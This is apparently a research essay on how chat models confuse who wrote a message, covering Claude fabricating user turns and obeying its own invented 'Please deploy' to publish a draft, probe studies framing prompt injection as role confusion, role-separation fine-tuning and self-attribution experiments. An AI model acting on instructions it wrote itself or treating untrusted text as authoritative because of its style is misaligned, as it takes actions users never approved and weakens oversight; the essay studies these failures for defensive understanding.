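A harness error can't easily explain everything. The behaviour appeared in both Claude Code and Cursor. Cursor's staff later said that false interruptions had become much less common but fake user messages were still an open problem, so fixing one harness fault didn't stop the fake messages. Dwyer's theory that Claude Code mislabels private reasoning also fits the wording of the messages badly. Private reasoning usually works through a request and its results, so it is unlikely to include thanks to the assistant and a promise to check flights by hand.

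Lost tags are a better explanation for Opus 5, though the tags may have been outweighed rather than lost. The two services accept a conversation as a list of messages and add the tags themselves, so the tags were presumably present. There were only three dashes between them, and the model seems to have given more weight to the look of the text than to the closing tag. That would explain why a single sentence about a chat was enough to fix the problem. A coding agent already has a long system prompt and a session full of tags, so this account explains much less about that case.

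Very long context can't be necessary for an overrun, since three dashes can trigger one. It may still raise the rate in coding sessions, as Dwyer's readers suspected. But long sessions contain more turns, so they would have more overruns even if the risk per turn were constant. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to record where overruns occur in each session. They would be spread evenly over the turns if the risk were constant, but concentrated towards the end if long context raised it.

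Training on user text is the hardest explanation to test from outside. Models learn much about users even from messages that the mask excludes, so a model's ability to write a convincing user message doesn't reveal which mask the developer used. The most likely explanation for the coding agents' behavior is both that the harness gives Claude a turn before its question has been answered and that the model can predict the user's answer. Opus 5's unfinished documents seem to be a separate problem.

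### The invented users write like Claude

The post on the Opus 5 glitch noted that the invented users often used "genuinely", "honest" and long dashes, as Claude does. Nicholls found the same habits, along with "load-bearing", and used them to argue against a popular theory that Claude was leaking other people's prompts. The replies also contained details of Nicholls's own life, which were in Claude's saved memory and would not have appeared in a stranger's conversation. Together, the writing style and the personal details make a leak very unlikely.

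Claude's invented user turns are less useful for deciding what Anthropic trained on. The simulator that Naous and colleagues built from an assistant model kept some of the assistant's style even after training only on real users' turns. The style of Claude's invented turns is therefore compatible with training on real users, training on synthetic dialogues, or no direct training on the user's part at all.

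The style also varies. One reader of the *Opus 5 Glitch Text* post thought the text felt much more human than Claude's usual prose, and many of the invented messages are in careless lower case. Nobody has tried a blind comparison.

The subject matter of the replies weakly suggests synthetic training data. One reply was a 28-message conversation with every turn numbered and labelled, and many others involved mental health crises or attempts to talk Claude out of its rules. A reader took this as a sign that the model was drawing on its safety training. The poster replied that people share disturbing replies rather than ordinary ones, such as recipes, but agreed that safety themes came up more often than average. Nicholls's examples can't settle the question, because Claude had notes on Nicholls's research into delusions when it wrote them.

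### The same fault in speech

A voice model can audibly continue as the user. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for a model that takes in and produces speech directly, describes rare cases in testing where the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice resembling the tester's.

OpenAI added a separate classifier that compares the model's speech with the approved voice during generation and blocks the output if they don't match. Text has no equivalent of an approved voice. A harness could search Claude's output for a heading such as "Human:". That search would have caught the messages Young saw but missed "Please deploy", which had no heading.

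## Role boundaries: telling the user's words from the assistant's

Claude did no real harm when it obeyed its own "Please deploy", because Dwyer recounts that it later fixed the typos and republished the article. Dwyer still considered the error serious and argued that it differs from both hallucination and a lack of permission limits. That seems right, because Claude had listed the typos correctly and had the tools to publish, but was wrong about who had written "Please deploy".

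A model has two cues to who wrote a passage, the role tag at the start of the message and the style of the text. Style here includes vocabulary, sentence structure and whether the text is a request or a response. Users tend to write short requests, often carelessly typed, and assistants tend to write long, tidy answers. If the harness tagged Claude's output correctly, the two cues conflicted for "Please deploy", because it had the assistant tag but read like an order from a user.

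### Why logs give little reason to prefer the tag

In an ordinary conversation log, a message's role tag and its writing style nearly always indicate the same speaker. Training penalises a model for predicting replies badly, but when the two cues agree, the model can predict equally well using either one. The log therefore doesn't determine which cue the model will learn to use.

A toy classifier makes this more exact. Suppose it decides whether a passage came from the user by computing a score

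z = a·t + b·s

and turning it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z). The tag signal t is +1 under a user tag and −1 under an assistant tag. The style signal s is +2 for text that reads like a user's and −2 for text that reads like an assistant's. Style gets the larger number because it shows in every sentence of a long message, while the tag appears once. Training sets the weights a and b.

If tag and style always agree, the loss depends only on a + 2b. The weights a = 5, b = 0 use only the tag and the weights a = 0, b = 2.5 use only the style, but both fit the log equally well. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so if both weights start at zero, b becomes twice as large as a. With a = 1 and b = 2, a typical user message scores 1 + 4 = 5, which means a 99.3% chance that it is the user's. Assistant-style text under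 a user tag scores 1 − 4 = −3, which means a 4.7% chance. The classifier therefore follows style over the tag when they conflict, even though it makes no mistakes on its training data.

One objection is that real logs do contain conflicts, and a confident classifier incurs a high loss when it gets them wrong. In this example, a conflict has a loss of about 3.05 and an ordinary message about 0.007. If one message in 500 were a conflict, conflicts would account for nearly half of the total loss, and further training would shift weight towards the tag.

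Chat models are trained to predict what the assistant says next, not to name the speaker. Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph that the assistant wrote and asks for a shorter version. The role tag marks the paragraph as the user's, but its style may suggest the assistant. The right reply is the same whoever wrote the paragraph, so misjudging the source doesn't make the model's prediction worse. The model learns to rely on the tag only when such a conflict changes the right reply.

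The argument also doesn't apply equally throughout a message. At the start of a turn there is no style to go by, so the model needs the tag to identify whose turn it is. A thousand tokens later, the text provides plenty of evidence of who is speaking, and there is much less pressure to track the tag.

Training on deployment logs may lead a model to rely more on style than on role tags to identify the speaker. When a harness puts its own notice under the user tag, a good reply treats the text as an automatic notice rather than the user's words. A model trained on many such replies learns that the tag can be wrong.

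### Measuring the role signal inside a model

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for these cues in the internal activity of chat models. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes for each token. Training the probe on real conversations would have caused the problem just described, because user text has user tags and also looks like questions, and the probe could have learned either feature.

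They used ordinary web text instead. For each model they took 250 passages and made five copies of each, under the tags for system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. The words in the five copies were identical, so the probe could only tell them apart by the effect of the tag on the network's activity. At each layer, the probe gives role r the probability

P(r | h) = e^(w_r·h + c_r) / Σₖ e^(w_k·h + c_k)

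Here h is the list of numbers the layer computes for one token, w and c are the weights and constants the probe learns, and the sum runs over all the roles.

Some templates place the assistant's answer after a block of reasoning, which moves it later in the sequence. To keep the probe from relying on position, Ye and colleagues put random filler in the reasoning block and matching filler before the other roles. They also excluded the tag tokens from the probe's data.

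They then applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. They ran it once with the correct tags, once with no tags and once with the entire conversation inside user tags. The table gives the average score, from a middle layer of the network, for the role each piece of text originally had.

| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
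|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User text, user score | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant text, assistant score | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The tags made almost no difference. Under the user tag, the reasoning text got a user score of 2% and the assistant's answers got 1%. The text's style alone had produced the internal signal that the probe had learned to associate with a tag.

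Because the first test used only one conversation, about tomatoes, Ye and colleagues repeated it on 200 conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They kept the human users' messages, had each model write new replies, and then wrapped everything in tool tags. The users' text had a user score of 84% to nearly 100% with correct tags and 76% to 88% with tool tags. The assistant score of the replies stayed between 85% and 98%. The pattern held from the early layers to the late ones.

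The tag had some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, moving users' text into tool tags lowered the text's user score from 99.7% to 87.6%. The toy classifier behaves similarly because its tag weight is small but not zero.

These results show that tag and style push the network's activity in overlapping directions, but the network may still distinguish the two. A linear probe finds one direction for each role, and the network could store the tag in another direction that the probe missed. Training a probe on real dialogue with the tags shuffled at random could test this, because style would then not help predict the tag.

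There is some evidence that the scores matter for behaviour, though they leave much of it unexplained. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system message and the user's message contained conflicting instructions. They used the ratio of the system score to the user score to predict which instruction the model would follow. Given one case where the model followed the user's instruction and one where it didn't, the ratio ranked the two correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for prompt length and 50% for guessing.

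The security consequence is that text from an untrusted source may gain a trusted speaker's authority by sounding like that speaker.

### What fine-tuning teaches in place of roles

Ye and colleagues studied finished models, so their results can't show that training on conversations caused the reliance on style. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, did the training themselves. They studied the boundary between system and user messages rather than the one between user and assistant messages, but the same problem of correlated cues arises.

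They wrote about 2,300 examples using 50 system instructions. Each system message set a task, such as labelling a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical. The user's message was ambiguous, for example "What if humans could live forever?" The right output was "Hypothetical", because the model was supposed to classify the question rather than answer it. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples, then tested it on a different system task with user messages designed to draw it away from that task. The share of correct responses rose from 10% to 90% on the easiest of four test sets, and from 4% to 33% on the two hardest.

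The model had learned to obey certain kinds of task wherever they appeared. This made it seem to understand roles, because those kinds of task had always appeared in the system message during training. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, a model that understood the roles should have followed the other instruction, but its outputs stayed largely the same.

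To fix this, they added training examples with the contents swapped, so that the kind of task no longer revealed the role. Accuracy on the two hardest test sets rose from 33% to 96% and from 33% to 72%. This is the best direct support for the argument about logs, because the model learned the wrong cue when the cues always agreed and did much better once they didn't.

The repaired model relied on another shortcut. It treated the first text in its input as the instruction and gave everything after it roughly equal standing. When Wang and colleagues put a few harmless general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message, accuracy on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Accuracy fell similarly when they inserted blank tokens, and when they left the text unchanged and altered only the numbers that encode each token's position.

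The probes later showed the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues scrambled conversations, removed their tags and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the beginning had a system score near 100%, while the real system prompt scored about 5%.

More varied training data also reduced the position shortcut, but Wang and colleagues doubted that fixing shortcuts one at a time would ever remove them all. They instead tried to strengthen the signal that distinguishes the roles. Training the tokens that mark the tags barely helped, but leaving a gap in the position numbers worked better. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. They changed it to k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512. This shifts the position of every user token, which helps indicate the token's role however far it is from the tag.

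With the original training data, the gap raised Llama's accuracy from 33% to 62% on one hard test set, but only from 33% to 37% on the other. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on the easiest set and barely changed on ordinary requests. The swapped examples helped much more on both hard sets, so the gap seems useful alongside better data but can't adequately replace it.

These small experiments used only 50 instructions, and deployment logs are far more varied. Users ask for almost everything, so a model can't easily learn that a particular kind of task signals the user. It could still learn that requests in general come from users, because assistants seldom give orders. Such a model would treat "Please deploy" as the user's words wherever it appeared. Nobody outside Anthropic can run these probes on Claude, so this is only a plausible explanation for Dwyer's case.

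### Mistaken identity in 2022

Dialogue models confused speakers before role tags became standard. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2022) studied BlenderBot, a chat model from Facebook, after fine-tuning it on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game. The model received a character, its description and the name of its partner's character. In one conversation, the model played a kitchen helper and its partner played a hunter selling meat. When the hunter asked for three cents, the model replied that it was "just a poor hunter". At the point of the mistake, it gave "hunter" a probability of 0.39 and "helper" a probability of 0.12.

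Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version of the model and marked every message in which it seemed to believe it was someone else.

| Version | Messages with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which reads the last 128 tokens | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Longer input of 1,024 tokens | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Extra training to name the speaker | 10.00% | 49.0% |
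| Extra training against out-of-character words | 10.51% | 43.0% |
| Separate classifier chooses among draft replies | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| Repeated attention to the character's profile, longer input | 4.00% | 23.8% |
| Repeated attention to the profile plus the classifier, 128 tokens | 2.23% | 14.7% |
| Human players | 1.34% | 5.0% |

The error rate rose slightly when the input limit increased from 128 to 1,024 tokens, though with so few conversations the rise could be chance. At 128 tokens, the model's character description dropped out of the input after a few turns, while at 1,024 it always fit, so losing the description clearly wasn't the main cause of the errors.

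Shuster and colleagues examined the model's attention, meaning which parts of the input most influenced each new word. Most of the attention went to words that appeared in both the input and the reply, and almost none went to the characters' names. The most successful change to the network made it process the names and descriptions again, separately from the rest of the conversation, for every word it generated. Like the gap in position numbers, this change strengthened a true signal that the model had underused.

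Surprisingly, the version with extra training to name the speaker made more identity mistakes in conversation than the original, even though it picked the right character out of 427 about 87% of the time in a separate test. A model that can identify who is speaking can still speak as the wrong person.

The 2022 error rates are a poor guide to current assistants. BlenderBot was small, and its task was harder in one respect, because crowdworkers had written both characters' lines, so general style gave few clues about who was speaking. But models can still take on their partner's identity in conversations between AI agents.

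### Learning another speaker's voice under the assistant tag

A model can follow the tags and still speak as the wrong person if its training data contains the wrong voice under the assistant tag. This happened in an experiment in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, PlurPO, was meant to stop a model from siding with users who describe a personal conflict.

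The model, Qwen3-8B, first identified three other people whom the user's actions might affect. It then wrote ten candidate replies, some with a prompt to respond from the perspective of one of those people. A frozen copy of the model played the user and each of the three people in turn, accepting or vetoing each reply. Training favoured replies that everyone accepted over replies that someone vetoed.

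For a prompt x, a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, the loss was

L = −log σ(β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]) − (α / |y₁|) log π(y₁|x)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, |y₁| is the length of the preferred reply and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z). The first part rewards the model for raising the probability of y₁ relative to y₂, with β controlling how strongly. The second part, weighted by α, trains the model to imitate y₁ word for word, just as supervised fine-tuning would, so if y₁ is in the voice of a betrayed girlfriend, the model is trained to write in that voice. The prompt x is the user's original message, without the instruction that asked for another person's perspective.

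The method greatly reduced the model's tendency to side with users, but the model sometimes answered as a character in the user's story and described its own hurt feelings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured this by using a judge model to check whether the speaker claimed to have lived through the events. Harsh criticism didn't count, since an outsider can be harsh. The model spoke as a participant in 3.4% of replies to general requests for advice and 26.7% of replies to statements of harmful intent. Many of those statements are bare confessions, such as "I cheated on her last weekend", which may be more likely than a question to prompt a reply in the voice of the injured party.

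The imitation term looks like the main cause. In a separate set of runs on advice questions, the rate was 0.6% with α at 0, 1.8% at 0.5 and 12.9% at 0.8. Setting α to 0 nearly removed the problem in these runs, but the model then endorsed the user's actions in 80% of the replies that took a clear stance, compared with 57% with α at 0.5 and 53% for human advisers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept α at 0.5 and added another round of training. The frozen copy of the model sorted new replies by whether they were in an assistant's voice or a participant's, and training favoured the assistant's. The rate of replies in a participant's voice fell from 3.4% to 0.6% on advice questions and from 26.7% to 4.9% on harmful statements. The model could evidently distinguish the voices well enough to label them even while replying in the wrong one, much like the 2022 model that could name the speaker.

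Deployment logs could cause the same problem. Many products have a system prompt that tells the assistant to play a character. If a developer removes those system prompts but keeps the replies, the log contains characters' voices under the assistant tag with nothing to explain them. Checking that the tags are correct would not catch this.

### Pasted text, transcripts and users who write like models

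So far we have treated style as a misleading cue and the tag as the correct one. Some ordinary conversations are harder because whoever sent a passage may not have written it.

When a user pastes the assistant's answer back and asks for changes, the tag correctly identifies the user as the sender, even though the assistant wrote the text, as its style indicates. A model that relied only on the tag would attribute the assistant's words to the user. In the tomato conversation, the assistant's answers kept a 92% assistant score under the user tag, which would be reasonable if the score measured whether an assistant wrote the text. The 1% user score is more worrying because it suggests that the same signal doesn't record who sent the text.

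A user might paste in an assistant's answer after deleting a warning from it, then ask the assistant to continue from there. A model that identifies speakers by style could treat the altered text as its own advice. It might also judge the text leniently, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical text attributed to another model. A model that can recognise an assistant's style may still be unable to recognise its own messages.

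A quoted transcript puts a second set of speakers inside the user's message. A user might paste in a customer service chat and ask whether the agent was polite. To answer, the model has to track who said what in the chat while treating all of it as material from the user. If the chat ends with the customer asking for a refund, the model should assess the agent's politeness and not respond to the refund request. Similarly, the examples by Wang and colleagues contain a question that the model should classify rather than answer.

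The probe results from Ye and colleagues are ambiguous. A conversation wrapped in a single user tag looks much like a pasted transcript, and a competent reader of a transcript would keep track of the speakers inside it. Some of what the probes measured may therefore be good reading comprehension. However, the signal for a quoted speaker overlaps with the signal for a real one, which is a problem because the model needs to distinguish them.

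Conversations with several real people cause similar errors. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) describes assistants in homes, care settings and cars that attributed one person's history to another. It also reports that training on two-person dialogue made models drift from their roles and positions in longer group conversations. The usual template has one user tag, so unless the software adds names, a model can tell two users apart only by style and content.

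The reverse problem occurs when a user writes like a model, either because they drafted the message with a chatbot or because they normally write in tidy paragraphs with headings. The message then resembles the assistant's writing, and only the role tag correctly identifies the speaker. The probe results suggest that the model might represent such a message as the assistant's, but they are inconclusive. In the larger test, each model had written the assistant's replies itself, so the score could reflect that model's own style more than assistant prose in general.

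Logs in which many users write like assistants might be helpful for training. They break the link between tag and style, much as the swapped examples did for Wang and colleagues, so training on them could make the model rely more on the tag. The benefit depends on the replies, because the model can predict the assistant's next message without either cue if that message would be the same whoever had written the user's text. The most useful examples would be those where the right reply depends on who is speaking, such as "Yes, go ahead and commit", which authorises a commit only when the user writes it.

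## Self-attribution: recognising its own earlier messages

A model has to distinguish its own words from other people's to handle "Yes, go ahead and commit" correctly. Researchers often test this by asking a model whether it wrote a given text, but that question can have more than one right answer.

A message can be a model's own by slot, if the chat template puts it under the assistant tag; by weights, if a network with exactly the model's weights generated it; or by style, if it reads like something the model would write. These three criteria usually agree in a fresh conversation but often don't in a log.

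| Message | By slot | By weights | By style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply the model has just written | yes | yes | yes |
| A logged reply from an earlier version | yes | no | probably |
| The model's reply, pasted back by the user | no | yes | yes |
| A reply that a programmer invented | yes | no | perhaps not |
| A reply the model wrote while playing a pirate | yes | yes | no |

Suppose a company trains version 3 of an assistant on version 2's conversations. The replies in those logs have the assistant tag, but version 2's weights generated them. Their style is probably close to version 3's, because a company's successive models tend to share much of their training data. If someone asks version 3 whether it wrote one of these replies, "yes" is right if "it" means whatever writes under the assistant tag, wrong if "it" means version 3's weights, and roughly right if "it" means a model with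 this writing style.

Authorship by weights, meaning that the model's own weights generated the text, is the hardest kind for a language model to detect. Apart from rounding errors, the model computes the same internal states for a passage whether it generated the tokens or a programmer pasted them in, so it can at most judge how likely it would have been to write those words at that point.

In principle that judgement could be precise. Suppose version 2's text averages 0.02 higher in log-probability per token under version 2 than under version 3. Over 300 tokens the difference adds up to 6, which makes a typical reply about 400 times (e⁶) as likely to come from version 2 as from version 3. But version 3 can't work this out without version 2's probabilities, which it doesn't have.

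### Lower entropy on its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for recognition in a model's predictions as well as in its answers. At each position in a text, they computed the entropy

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the probability that the model gives to token v as the next one, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.056 nats. If it finds four tokens equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 nats.

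When Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processed its own chat replies, the median entropy was 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web text. This is weak evidence of recognition, because the web text also differed in subject and had no chat template around it.

A better comparison used 20 prompts, such as "How do vaccines work?", and replies from Llama and four chat models from other families. It presented each reply to Llama in the assistant's slot, in the user's slot and with no template. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own replies in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's slot. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on Llama's replies as on the others'.

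To check whether Llama just writes more predictable answers than the other models, Asvin G. and Lindsey had all five chat models read all five sets of replies. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. Predictability alone can't explain this, because it would give every model its lowest entropy on the same set.

The advantage grew with model size. It was essentially absent in chat models of about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those of about 70 billion. The exact shape of this trend is uncertain because each size class had only two or three models, and they came from different families.

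All the comparison texts came from other model families. The experiment therefore shows that a large chat model processes its own replies differently from those of unrelated models, but it did not test replies from earlier versions of the same model, which matter most for deployment logs.

### What each training stage added

OLMo-3 32B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, comes with a checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, for each stage of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey had every checkpoint read its own replies and those of the five chat models.

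| Checkpoint | In the assistant's slot | In the user's slot or with no template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy on its own text | Higher entropy on its own text |
| After preference training | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the largest widening of the gap |

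Supervised fine-tuning produced the effect only under the assistant tag. Preference training extended it to text outside that tag, and reinforcement learning strengthened it everywhere.

Surprisingly, the effect appeared before reinforcement learning, the only stage that relies on the model's own current output. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training were enough to produce it, though both used off-policy text. A model can evidently learn to treat its own writing differently by training on text it didn't write. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of why chat models agree too readily with users, reports that in 125,000 of OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one.

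According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the last part of the base model's training also included instruction data and reasoning written by OpenAI models. Ai2 left out the chat template and its special tokens because trial models trained with them kept writing them in their answers. In one trial, the score on school maths fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer parse the answers. So the base model was trained on many instructions and replies without role tags, yet it showed no clear difference on its own text. This suggests that the role tags or the loss mask matter, though instructions and replies were also a small part of its training data overall.

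Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a chain of effects that would need no on-policy training. They measured how one new token changes the entropy of the next prediction. If S = −log p is the surprise of the new token, the relative change was roughly

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, so the first term averages zero. Text written by someone else may contain more surprising tokens, which raise the entropy. The constant β was near zero in the base model and on web text, but strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Fine-tuning on assistant replies could make the model more confident in its predictions during the assistant's turn. Its own text would then contain fewer surprising tokens, which would lower the entropy further.

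One weakness of the table is that each checkpoint read a different set of replies as "its own", and preference training and reinforcement learning may have made those replies easier for any model to predict. The four checkpoints did not read one another's replies, which would have controlled for this, as it did for the five chat models.

### Claiming authorship in words

A model that has lower entropy on its own text won't necessarily say that it wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama an open request such as "Think of a food", sometimes supplied the opening words "Haggis is", and afterwards asked it whether someone had written the start of its answer. For five topics where Llama usually reported the inserted words, they replaced the stored internal states for the user's request with those for a request that matched the inserted words, such as "Describe haggis". Llama then almost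 never reported the insertion.

The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete. It also worked when they left out the part of the change along the directions for entropy and surprise, and that part alone had no effect. Llama seems to have compared its answer with what the request would have led it to write, through a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar comparison as a possible explanation of self-recognition in general.

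A successor reading an old log can make this comparison too, but it would compare the old reply with its own plan. If version 2 liked to talk about haggis and version 3 prefers pizza, version 3 may mistake a genuine reply for an insertion.

When a model sees a text without the conversation it came from, whether it claims authorship depends more on the text's style than on which weights produced it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. The average probability of "Me" was 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and similarly high for those written by the base model, which has different weights. For summaries that the same chat model had written in character, the average ranged from 0.89 for a librarian to 0.05 for a pirate.

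Low entropy can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also had very low entropy on famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, but correctly identified them as text it hadn't written.

Training beyond the base model also seems to affect a model's explicit claims about authorship. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter chat model recognised its own text in several tasks, while its base version did poorly. But these tests are easy to misread. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judge a set of texts to which each contributed equally, so a model that always denies authorship is right 90% of the time. Full transcripts also contain other clues. On harmless transcripts, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 did best on coding sessions and was near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

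### The same words in three slots

To study how a message's slot affects whether a model treats it as its own, researchers have to control for the message's style and which model wrote it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* with 150 neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens each, such as a description of a ledger page with three entries. The descriptions contained no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions. Each appeared once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message. None of the 25 open models had written them, so "its own message" here means only a message in the assistant's slot.

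They first checked whether a model's internal states set the assistant version apart. Let D_AU be the distance between the states for the assistant and user versions of a text, and define D_AS and D_US in the same way, with S for system. The ratio for the assistant is

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS) / 2]

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from both, R_A is 0.2. The corresponding ratio for the user version is 10 / [(10 + 2) / 2], or about 1.67. A layer counted as marking the model's own messages if R_A was the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of 75 test texts. A model counted as marking its own messages if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network met that threshold.

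Thirteen of the 25 models had this mark, which Li and colleagues call a self-index. In Qwen3.8-27B, all 64 layers had it. Even when the models weren't asked about authorship, those with a stronger mark changed their next-token probabilities more when a text moved into the assistant's slot.

They then asked each model who had written the message, with "you", "the user" and "the system" as the options. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for user or system messages. Seven models passed. The table gives their results with reasoning turned on, though MiMo answered without writing any reasoning.

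| Model | "You" for an assistant message | "You" for a user or system message, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

"Recognition" covers a wide range here. EXAONE passed while disowning five out of six messages in its own slot.

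Thirteen of the 25 models had the internal mark, including all seven that passed. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the chance of all seven having it would be 0.004 (the number of ways to choose 7 models from 13, divided by the number of ways to choose 7 from 25). This calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven are gpt-oss models and two are from the Qwen3.8 series, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The other six models with the mark did not pass, so the mark is not sufficient for recognition.

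Model size mattered less than it did for entropy. Two models with 9 billion parameters had the mark at every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion did not qualify. This is another reason to think the two experiments measured different things.

### Removing and creating recognition

A correlation across models can't show that a model uses the mark. Li and colleagues therefore edited it in six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the states for the assistant and user versions differed most. They then changed a state x to

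x + (y − x)BBᵀ

where y is the state for the same token in the other version and the columns of B are the eight directions. This copies the difference in slot from one version to the other and leaves everything else in x alone.

Giving an assistant message the user's values lowered the rate of "you" to 7% or less in all seven cases. In gpt-oss-120b, for example, the rate fell from 99% to nearly zero. The reverse edit made models claim user messages as their own, but less reliably, closing 65% of the gap in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning and only 9% in GLM-5.3-Flash. Edits in random directions had much smaller effects. The models still named the last number in the message and multiplied two-digit numbers correctly at least 93% of the time, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

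The same edits affected a number-guessing game in which nobody asked about authorship. In one message, the writer said they would set the number. If that message was in the assistant's slot, the model was the setter and should reply "Go ahead", but if it was in the user's slot, the model should guess. Li and colleagues tried two versions of the rules with each model and analysed only the nine pairings of model and rules in which the unedited model played correctly.

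Removing the mark from gpt-oss-120b's own announcement made the model stop acting as the setter in all 100 games. Other results were more mixed. For Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removing the mark changed nothing, but adding it to a user's announcement made the model act as the setter in 5% or 25% more games, depending on the rules. In each of the nine combinations, at least one of the two edits had the predicted effect, and neither had the opposite effect. The mark therefore influences how some models act, but they must also be able to work out their role from something else.

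MiMo and EXAONE failed the game before any editing, usually acting as the setter even when the user had claimed that role. Both had passed the question about authorship, though only weakly, so a model that can say who wrote a message may still not act on that knowledge. The ability to act on it mattered when Claude published Dwyer's draft.

### A template effect and a training conjecture

Part of the mark comes from formatting. The template for Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages but not before user messages. When Li and colleagues removed this block, the probability of "you" with reasoning off fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the mark remained in only 9 of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network. Removing the block had less effect with reasoning on, when the model still attributed 63% of its messages to itself.

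The templates of all seven models that passed add something to assistant messages beyond the role name, but these additions aren't strictly necessary. Gemma-4-31B's template adds nothing beyond the role name, yet the model also recognised its own messages when the description came after a user's request instead of opening the conversation. In the two gpt-oss models, hiding the extra tokens weakened recognition but did not remove it.

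Details smaller than the role tag can therefore matter when training on logs. If a developer formats old conversations without the empty block but the product includes it, the model is trained on input that lacks one of its strongest signs of who wrote a message.

Formatting also complicates the comparison between Qwen3.8-27B and two older models with the same architecture, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B. The older models had no mark beyond the first third of the network and attributed at most 2% of their own messages to themselves when they reasoned. Li and colleagues conclude that architecture alone doesn't produce the mark. They conjecture that it forms in training that rewards a model for separating its own records from everything else, such as reinforcement learning in an agent harness.

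The older templates lack the empty block, so the models differed in format as well as training. The difference in format could explain most of the gap in the results without reasoning, because Qwen3.8 without the block behaves much like its predecessors. It is a poor explanation of the results with reasoning, where Qwen3.8 claimed 63% of its messages even without the block. Something in its training probably changed, but there is no direct evidence that the change was practice in a harness.

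### Why the tag matters here when style outweighed it before

These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who used role probes and found that style outweighs tags. Both teams studied gpt-oss-20b. In the probe experiment, assistant-style text still scored as the assistant's under a user tag. In the self-attribution experiment, the model attributed to itself 78% of the messages in the assistant's slot and none of those in the user's.

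The main difference is that Li and colleagues used descriptions that sounded like neither speaker, so the tag was the only cue. In the gardening conversation, the style suggested one speaker and the tag another.

The toy classifier from the previous section behaves in both ways with the same weights. Its tag weight is 1 and its style weight is 2. Neutral text has a style signal of 0, so it scores +1 under a user tag and −1 under an assistant tag, which correspond to a 73% and a 27% chance that the text is the user's. Assistant-style text has a style signal of −2, so under a user tag it scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, and the classifier attributes it to the assistant despite the tag. A weak cue can therefore determine the result when there are no other cues. The role probes fit this account too, because they learned to read the tags from web text that was identical under every tag.

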